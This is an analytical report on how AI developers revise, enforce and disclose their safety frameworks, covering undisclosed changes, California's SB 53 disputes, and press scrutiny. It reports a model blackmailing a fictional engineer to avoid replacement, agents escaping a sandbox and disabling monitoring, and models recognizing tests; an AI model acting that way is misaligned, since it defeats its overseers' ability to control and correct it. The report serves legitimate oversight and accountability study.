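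That example comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how often developers' own explanations identify the changes they make to their safety frameworks. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every retrievable public version of twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. The pairs come from seven companies because the others had published only one version.

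A commitment is a statement of what the company does, will do or may do. The study looks for each commitment in the next version and classifies it as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, or moved to another document or to a section of nonbinding recommendations. New commitments count as additions. A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording alone doesn't count. A commitment strengthened in one way and weakened in another is classified as weakened.

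The next step is to read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, and ask whether a reader would learn of each material change. Meta said that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations," so Zhu counts this as announced. Microsoft doubled the maximum time between reviews of its framework from six months to twelve, but described this only as "adjusting the update cadence." This counts as partly announced because a reader would know what had changed but not in which direction. OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models, leaving only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this, so it counts as silent.

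Zhu then calculates two rates. The strict rate is the share of material changes that are silent or only partly announced, and the lenient rate is the share that are silent. Anthropic made 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0, of which 28 were announced, 31 were partly announced and 27 were silent. The strict rate is (31 + 27) / 86, or 0.67, and the lenient rate is 27 / 86, or 0.31.

Anthropic announced the most important change, the loss of the unilateral pause. In one of the 27 silent changes, it dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. The list's only entry was the ability to carry out or automate sophisticated cyberattacks, the danger that led OpenAI to restrict Astra six months later. Anthropic also moved its security-audit commitments, in much vaguer form, to its separate compliance framework without telling readers where they had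 gone.

Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account of the revision:

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
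| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

Across these eight revisions, 64 percent of the material changes were silent on the strict measure and 30 percent on the lenient one. The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no account of its changes. In June 2026, xAI replaced its 50 percent limit on the dishonesty rate with a general statement about judging whether risks are acceptable. Grok 4.20's rate had been well under the limit, so the limit may not have been constraining xAI.

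Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to 48 percent when the 173 new commitments are included, so the study doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

Companies were also less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. On the lenient measure, the figures were nearly equal, at 33 and 30 percent. Companies were about equally likely to omit either kind of change entirely, but when they weakened a commitment, they more often named the subject without making the direction clear. Zhu doesn't conclude that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about what they have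 added.

The numbers are less certain than they look. Claude, Anthropic's language model, did much of the coding, including for Anthropic's policies. Zhu reviewed many of the results, but Zhu had written the rules and knew the study's aims, and no other person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items, their agreement with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change was 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

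The lenient rate also fell from 53 percent to 30 as Zhu rechecked disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. Both rates count every material change equally, so dropping a promise to pause training counts the same as making a review less frequent.

### Learning or retreat?

Karnofsky regards the original policy as a first draft and wants people to judge each revision on its merits. "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," he writes, but not hard to change every policy for any reason. Defenders of published commitments can add that publication made Anthropic's retreat visible and damaging to the company. An unpublished policy could have changed without any outsider knowing.

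The headline change was visible, so the chance of discovery in the previous section's calculation was close to 100 percent. Karnofsky spent about a year pushing for the revision. In the comments on his post, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company "to a mast," and argued that a promise a company can change at any time isn't a commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, or who had made plans because of it. Publication made the change harder and slower but didn't prevent it. The silent changes were much less likely to be discovered, so publication gave weaker protection against them.

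Some of what Anthropic describes does look like learning. Its biology tests were much less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick ones, and a long laboratory trial still gave ambiguous results. It also found that demanding but achievable goals got results. Karnofsky believes that without something like the old policy, Anthropic wouldn't have made its models as hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. When Anthropic considered changing those protections or granting exemptions, people often pointed out that it would have to explain any change in its next public report. He hopes the new goals will work in the same way, with embarrassment and performance reviews replacing the threat of a pause.

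Kaplan's reason is harder to count as learning, because Anthropic had already planned for careless competitors. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, described weaker pause commitments at four developers, including Anthropic, as "moving the goalposts".

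Whether a company loosens or tightens a commitment doesn't show whether the change was good. If companies promised too much in 2023, honest learning would mostly lead them to loosen their promises. One revision can also contain both good and bad changes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found clearer thinking about tests and safeguards in the 2025 revision, but not "much of a commitment."

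When a company changes a commitment, a specific safety reason based on experience is a better sign. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened one of the intervals between its full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. This loosened the commitment, but outsiders can check the explanation by looking at whether the later tests were better.

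Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. The old standard had excluded from its scope only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, including employees with regular access to the weights. Anthropic disclosed the change and argued that theft by those few employees wasn't an important part of the danger ASL-3 was meant to address. That may well be right, but a company that changes a standard just as it has to meet it should expect people to suspect that it couldn't meet the old one. Internal records showing when staff first proposed the change, and whether the company was on course to meet the old standard, would be much stronger evidence of its reasons than the public explanation.

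Anthropic has said that under its new policy it will try not to lower its published safety goals simply because it can't achieve them. Its claim to have learned how to make better promises will look stronger if it misses a goal, reports the failure and keeps the goal. If it lowers the goals whenever they become inconvenient, the skeptics will have been right about the new policy as well as the old one.

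### What a marked-up comparison would add

A redline is a copy of a document that marks every insertion and deletion since the last version. Anthropic has published redlines for several revisions, but not for version 3.0. Its changelog entry for that version consists of one sentence describing a "comprehensive rewrite" and another linking to the announcement.

Zhu tested what a redline adds by tracing the next revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries fully announced three, named only the subject of a fourth and omitted the fifth. But the redline also marked trivial edits, and for two of the five changes, nothing Anthropic published made clear whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

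A redline is less useful for a rewrite because it would mark nearly every line. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list each material change and state its direction. For version 3.0, the list would have had 86 entries, including one for the abandoned list of dangerous abilities. The developer would decide which changes were material, but readers could check its list against the old and new versions.

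Outsiders can compare the versions themselves if they have both, but they don't always. Zhu found nine cases of a company replacing a framework file with a changed one under the same web address or version label. Two of the replacements contained material changes, and a reader who had saved only the newer file would have had no sign of an older one.

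## Can the law hold a developer to a promise it wrote itself?

Until recently, an American developer that broke its own safety framework mainly risked embarrassment. California's SB 53 changed that in January 2026. Within weeks, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new law, and it made a second accusation in September. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, but under two older laws that apply to any business.

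### How a published policy becomes a legal duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a company's framework must cover, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of models it uses internally. The company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. It chooses the tests, thresholds and responses without needing an official's approval, but it must then follow what it wrote.

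Outsiders can compare the framework with the risk summaries the company must publish at each launch. If the two don't match, the attorney general can seek a penalty that depends on the violation's severity. The act has no rule for counting violations, so a company that skips an assessment for one model might have committed one violation or several.

The act's ban on misleading statements is a separate duty, and the good-faith exception applies only to that ban. A company that fails to follow its framework cannot use the exception, even if it sincerely believed it was complying.

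Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, and made companies' risk assessments of internally used models confidential. An earlier version, which the committee also analyzed, would have required outside auditors to check, from 2030, whether developers followed their own protocols, but the final act requires no audits. The state therefore depends heavily on what developers publish, employees who come forward, and outsiders who read the documents closely.

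SB 53 also leaves older laws in place. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive ones nationwide. A misleading blog post can violate these laws just as a misleading framework can.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "ambiguous" rule

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, its report on a new coding model. This was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. The company added protections against misuse by customers, including an automated monitor for dangerous requests and identity checks for people who often use the model's advanced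 hacking abilities.

The dispute was about a different danger, that a model this good at hacking might act against OpenAI from the inside, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to another computer. The Midas Project argued that under the Preparedness Framework, a High cybersecurity rating also triggered safeguards against this kind of misbehavior, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

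OpenAI had supplied much of the evidence itself. It wrote in the system card that it had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but not in real time. It acknowledged that this monitoring couldn't prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report," the document in which OpenAI explains why its protections are sufficient.

OpenAI defended itself in the same system card. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every internal deployment of a High model needed the extra safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when the hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. It had no robust test for it, so it relied on its own experts' judgment and on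 substitute tests.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me." Gallagher notes that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously, so the company couldn't be sure that the new one fell short. The group also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

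In April 2025, before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said in passing that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer didn't intend. This suggests the critics didn't invent their reading to catch OpenAI out. But it is only one reader's interpretation, and OpenAI may still have meant what it now says it meant.

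A court would have to decide how much OpenAI's intention matters. In contract cases, judges often interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it, since that party could have written it more clearly. SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks. If courts gave developers the benefit of the doubt, a company could protect itself by writing unclear terms.

OpenAI presented its note as an explanation of what the framework had always meant, with clearer wording to follow in a later version. If it had presented the note as a material change, SB 53 would have required it to justify the change. If regulators accept explanations like this without question, a company could relax a rule in the same document that reveals it hasn't met the rule.

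OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating, and there has been no public sign of a penalty since.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second complaint concerns a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 and designates as its framework under SB 53. It covers four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for each danger except manipulation.

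OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI assigned no tiers in any of the three system cards. The Midas Project counts at least three violations of SB 53 this year. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," but that companies then have to follow those rules.

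OpenAI's promise was looser than the news coverage suggests. Forlini writes that OpenAI committed to giving each new model a tier in all four categories, with different safeguards for each tier. But in the framework, OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable," and it doesn't tie particular safeguards to any tier. It also says it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, which isn't quite a promise to publish the tier.

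For cyberattacks, the missing tier makes little practical difference. OpenAI's definition of Tier 3 is almost word for word the definition of Critical it gave in August when it announced its concerns about Astra, so anyone who knew OpenAI had rated Astra Critical could work out that Astra belonged in Tier 3.

The complaint is stronger on loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category. OpenAI says in its compliance framework that it currently estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from loss of control. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment by the time it released the model. If it didn't assess Astra for this, it seems to have skipped something its compliance framework describes as current practice.

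The law doesn't require particular headings, so OpenAI could reply that it published the assessment under another name. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment, which OpenAI expanded on September 9 to explain the limits of its tests, and also covers how the model reasons about being graded and supervised. But tests of how a model behaves don't settle what it could do if it tried to escape control, which is largely what the tiers are about. A Tier 2 model, for instance, can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, and a model could have that ability and still behave well in every test.

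In its statement to Fortune, OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific regulations. This answer is awkward because the newer framework is the one OpenAI chose for SB 53. A company can't satisfy a duty to follow one document by showing that it followed another, unless the two require the same thing.

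### Why keep two documents?

Anthropic had already separated its legal promises from its voluntary ones, as the first section described. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its RSP because it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher expects other companies to follow if the developer with the strongest reputation for safety treats a binding law as a reason to commit to as little as possible.

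Outside reviewers also focus on the voluntary policy. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, reviewers credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework that included commitments to outside audits. They also urged it to restore the pause commitments it had dropped from the RSP and to replace descriptive thresholds with numerical ones. Even if Anthropic made both changes to the RSP, its legal obligations to California might not increase.

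OpenAI's two documents differ most in what happens when a model becomes very dangerous. The Preparedness Framework requires a halt at the Critical level, but the compliance framework has no equivalent for Tier 3 models. In the compliance framework, OpenAI says it applies "appropriate" safeguards and won't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it doesn't quantify those levels. It says it "may" ask outside experts for help.

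However, the compliance framework covers some things that the voluntary one doesn't. It includes categories for manipulation and loss of control, although OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation and most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory." OpenAI also promises, as the EU code requires, to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what would undermine that judgment.

OpenAI could have innocent reasons for keeping two documents. The compliance framework lets it address California's law and the EU code together, using their definitions, and its researchers can revise the Preparedness Framework as the science changes. When it announced the compliance framework, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements."

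The best evidence that the law has led developers to promise less would be a promise that a company dropped because the law had made it binding. Anthropic abandoned its unilateral pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it had already put its SB 53 commitments in a separate document, so the company had little reason under the act to remove the pause from the RSP. Kaplan and Karnofsky gave other reasons for the change. Stelling and colleagues had also found many vague promises in 2025, before the law applied.

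The record supports the narrower criticism that both companies kept their most demanding promises out of the document that California can most easily enforce. They had an obvious reason to do so, because the attorney general could accuse them of breaking any specific promise in a compliance framework, and the act doesn't reward a company for promising more than its rivals.

A court might not accept this separation. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." The Preparedness Framework seems to fit that description, and OpenAI writes that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices." The attorney general could argue that both are binding. OpenAI could answer that the act requires only "a" framework and that it has clearly identified which document that is.

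Even if OpenAI won that argument, the voluntary document would still be subject to the ban on misleading statements, which covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document. The ban would help the state if OpenAI claimed to be using a safeguard that it wasn't using. It would help less if OpenAI sincerely promised to halt development and later changed its mind, because the promise might not have been misleading when OpenAI made it.

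Gallagher would rather have someone else write the standards, as an independent board does for American companies' financial accounts. The policy analyst Dean Ball says SB 53's lack of detail is arguably a strength, because AI is changing too fast for policymakers to know which standards are best. He is probably right about test scores and thresholds, which can become outdated within months. But legislators wouldn't have to predict anything about the technology to require a company to state what it will do at each of its own tiers.

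### California's suit against OpenAI

The penalties in SB 53 are tiny compared with the developers' revenue. Fortune's article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), citing a securities filing, put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, the maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, equals about eight minutes of revenue. This comparison doesn't estimate the cost of a delay, since a company that postpones a launch can keep selling its existing models. If a court counted each of the three releases in the second Midas Project complaint as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

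California is asking for much more in the suit that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from conduct he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He accuses the company of misleading the public and of creating a public nuisance, the legal term for something that endangers or interferes with the community at large.

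The first page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because a plaintiff can use the Unfair Competition Law to sue over a breach of another statute. But Bonta has not presented the suit as a test of whether OpenAI followed its SB 53 framework.

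Bonta's central allegation is that OpenAI's conduct did not match its public assurances. He says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to keep models from causing damage outside them. He alleges that OpenAI removed or left out safeguards during testing, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. In the complaint's introduction, he also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies," but he does not identify those policies, so the charge does not establish that OpenAI broke either of its published frameworks.

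Some of the material in the complaint comes from OpenAI's own publications. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cites a research report, published a month later, in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

A sentence in OpenAI's compliance framework could matter too: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." This means OpenAI runs its models in isolated environments with limited outgoing connections. In July, hundreds of agents found a way out of such an environment. The escape doesn't make the sentence false, because a sandbox can exist and still fail. The state would have a stronger case if it proved that OpenAI knew the isolation was unreliable and kept describing it this way.

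SB 53 may be a poor fit for the break-in. It defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI could contest each of those conditions. The older laws don't depend on these conditions, and they let Bonta ask for a court order as well as money.

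OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had responded to the break-in with technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for recognizing when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. Bonta's claims are still allegations, and OpenAI can challenge them in court.

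Federal officials are also investigating. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC had begun an inquiry that summer into possible violations of consumer protection law. The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and force changes to how it designs its models.

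Although an investigation is not evidence of deception, it means a developer can't limit its legal exposure to the one document it labels a compliance framework. Investigators can compare everything the company has told the public with its internal records, which the Midas Project can't see.

### Will developers become more careful, or quieter?

Suppose a company wants to announce that it monitors all of its agents in real time. If its lawyers worry about a lawsuit, they will ask the engineers whether the claim is true. The engineers may discover that the monitoring misses some training runs. The company can then extend the monitoring, which makes people safer, or it can announce that it uses "a range of monitoring techniques." The second option takes almost no effort and gives a court very little to enforce.

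OpenAI's compliance framework shows some signs of the second approach. Its legal department oversees revisions, and many of the commitments depend on words such as "may" and "appropriate." But such wording was common before SB 53 took effect, so fear of that law can't be the whole explanation.

Admissions of danger pose a harder problem, because a plaintiff can use them to show that a company knew of the danger. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity." The nonprofits agree with the warnings and call the companies "frank." They argue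 that companies that believe this and have no reliable way to control their systems must be stopped.

If that argument succeeds, a developer's lawyers will have a good reason to discourage future frank warnings. Bonta's suit creates a similar incentive, because one of its more striking claims, that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, is based on what the company told his office.

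Yet liability can also encourage disclosure when a company can be held liable for what it leaves out. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's November warning to prospective investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A company selling shares has a strong reason to include such a warning, because investors can sue if it conceals an important risk. SB 53 creates weaker pressure to disclose by requiring summaries of risk assessments. But a company can't summarize an assessment it never made, and the act lets it decide which assessments its framework calls for.

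So far, the threat of liability hasn't stopped OpenAI from publishing bad news, though it might have disclosed more without the legal risk. SB 53 was already in force in February when the company admitted that its internal monitoring was inadequate for a Safeguards Report and that it lacked a robust test of long-range autonomy. It published the finding about disabled monitoring in October, after the break-in had drawn the attention of officials. The February and October disclosures were both useful to its critics.

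OpenAI may have behaved differently toward investigators. Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, the company published its own accounts but would not hand over the records that would let the state check them.

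California tried to make candor less risky by keeping some information confidential. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months by default. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, as are reports of critical safety incidents. A developer may therefore be more honest with the state than it would be in a system card. But the Midas Project based both of its complaints on public documents, and it won't be able to read these.

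SB 53's good-faith exception protects a developer only against the law's ban on misleading statements. It doesn't stop a plaintiff from quoting an honest admission in a case under another law. Legislators could reduce that risk by limiting how plaintiffs use a developer's report of a safety problem if the report is prompt and complete, while keeping full liability for the harm itself and for concealing it. Without such protection, the developer that investigates its own failures most thoroughly may give its opponents the most evidence.

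## What have critics and journalists done with the documents?

Journalists and independent critics can read a safety document within hours of its release and don't have to prove that anyone broke a law, but they can only persuade. Their work makes AI safer if they find a real fault and the developer responds by changing how it tests, trains or releases its models. They have found plenty of faults, but clear cases of a developer changing its conduct in response are hard to find.

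### A missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published nothing about its safety tests. On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming." The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that there was no card because this was an "experimental" release, a limited rollout to collect feedback. TIME later pointed out that hundreds of millions of people could use the model for free by then.

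Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google's public promises. At the White House in 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report, including safety evaluations, on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In Seoul, it also promised to explain how outsiders such as governments help assess its models' risks. When Fortune asked whether British or American government testers had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google didn't answer.

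Google had publicly promised to write a model card, so the reporters could criticize it for not having one. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* raised the more serious problem that, without the card, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had done any safety evaluations.

Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16. Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight, and the card had only a brief section on safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager." He suggested that Google either hadn't finished its testing or had decided to withhold the results until it released the model to all its users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google replied that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate." In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google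 promised further reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon."

On April 28, Google expanded the card to 17 pages. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted eight pages on the gravest risks and half a page on outside testing. Jack Clark (2025), a cofounder of Google's rival Anthropic, drew attention to the hacking results in his newsletter, *Import AI 411*. He wrote that the model had improved so much that Google planned to test more often and work faster on safeguards. The model was approaching a threshold at which it could cut the cost of a major cyberattack to a tenth or less.

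For more than a month, the public used a model without knowing that it was approaching one of Google's own danger thresholds. Either Google had run the hacking tests before the release and could have told people then, or it released the model without knowing this itself. Google did change its conduct by adding tests and safeguards, but its own results prompted the change, not Fortune's article.

It isn't clear that the article sped up the card, either. Google had called the card forthcoming a week before the article appeared, though the reporters' questions may have prompted that answer. By May 9, Google had removed the promise of regular reports on dangerous capabilities from the card's introduction, saying instead that it might update its cards "from time-to-time."

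### What the lawmakers' letter achieved

In an August 2025 letter, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public." According to Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, they wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. The campaign group PauseAI organized the letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 parliamentarians.

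PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* presents the group's evidence and makes two charges. The first is that the late model card violated the "spirit" of a promise to assess risks before deployment. "Spirit" is a fair word, since the quoted promise was to assess the model, and Google says it did. The second is that Google explicitly violated its promise to explain the role of governments and other outsiders. This charge is stronger because reporters had asked Google directly and it hadn't answered, though Google could point out that the promise set no deadline and didn't clearly require an explanation for every model.

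The letter helped bring out some facts. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with Britain's AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. PauseAI had found none of those names in Google's reports. Google also told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its public release. Google left that out of the statement it sent to both Fortune and TIME, where it said only that its models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI" as part of the development process. Someone who read only the statement would probably have assumed that the government tested the model before release.

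Google wasn't the only company to publish late. TIME notes that OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after the tool's release, the same delay as for Google's first card. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's British director, said the group focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

Google's later record is better, though uneven. The company published a model card and a separate risk report for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A commenter on Zvi's review was glad they came out with the model instead of a month later, but complained that Google still hadn't named its outside testers. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes what outsiders found when they tested the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but calls them only "third party evaluator(s)." It gives more detail about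 hacking, reporting that the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish.

Google again published less detail with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi complained that Google had run the tests in its safety framework but given readers only a quick summary. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far longer, at more than 90 pages, with separate sections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. Google published it in October, the month it made the model generally available (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). A small group of cybersecurity partners had received the model on September 30 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*).

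Both the critics and new laws may have contributed to this improvement. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, three months before Gemini 3 Pro came out, and Google refers in its report on that model to its "systemic risk" assessment, using the EU law's term. SB 53's reporting duties followed in January 2026. Google would have had good reason to write longer reports even if Fortune had never asked about the missing one. But the critics may have helped indirectly by building support for such laws. Bankston told Fortune in April 2025 that legislators should impose unavoidable transparency requirements if companies kept breaking their promises.

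### Why publish that your model blackmails people?

Anthropic took a very different approach a month later, reporting in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model would sometimes resort to blackmail. Researchers had cast the model as an assistant at a fictional company and given it emails implying that it would soon be replaced by another AI system and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. It did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared the model's values.

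Anthropic also explained that this result didn't predict ordinary behavior, because the researchers had deliberately left the model little choice except to blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic described extreme actions such as blackmail as rare and difficult to elicit, though more common than in earlier models.

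TechCrunch and the BBC reported on the blackmail within a day or so. Both ran headlines about an AI model turning to blackmail, while the artificial setup needed a longer explanation. Samadi points out that a test of this kind can reveal a vulnerability without showing how general it is. Here, the 84 percent figure measures how often the model blackmailed someone in one contrived situation, and is very weak evidence of how often it would do so at a real company.

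Anthropic followed up in June 2025 with *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. Models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI also resorted to blackmail, some about as often as Claude. The study was useful to other researchers, and it was also convenient for Anthropic because it made the blackmail look like an industry-wide problem rather than a defect in Claude.

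Anthropic has since reported that newer Claude models no longer blackmail anyone in this test, and it credits changes in their training. This change in conduct is hard to attribute to the press, because Anthropic's researchers discovered the behavior before any journalist read about it and had good reasons to fix it anyway. The coverage may have made the problem more urgent, or led the company to keep reporting results on this test.

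The improvement is also hard to interpret because models increasingly recognize tests. The review *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic on this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less often than its predecessor, which would normally be reassuring, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell when it was being tested.

Anthropic had reasons to publish such an embarrassing result even if it writes these documents partly to protect itself. Publishing was less risky than it looked, because the victim was fictional and blackmail in a test didn't cross any capability threshold that would have delayed the release. Customers might have discovered similar behavior later, and Anthropic would have looked much worse if they had learned that it already knew. Publishing the result also made the rest of the card more believable, since readers tend to trust an author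 who includes some bad news.

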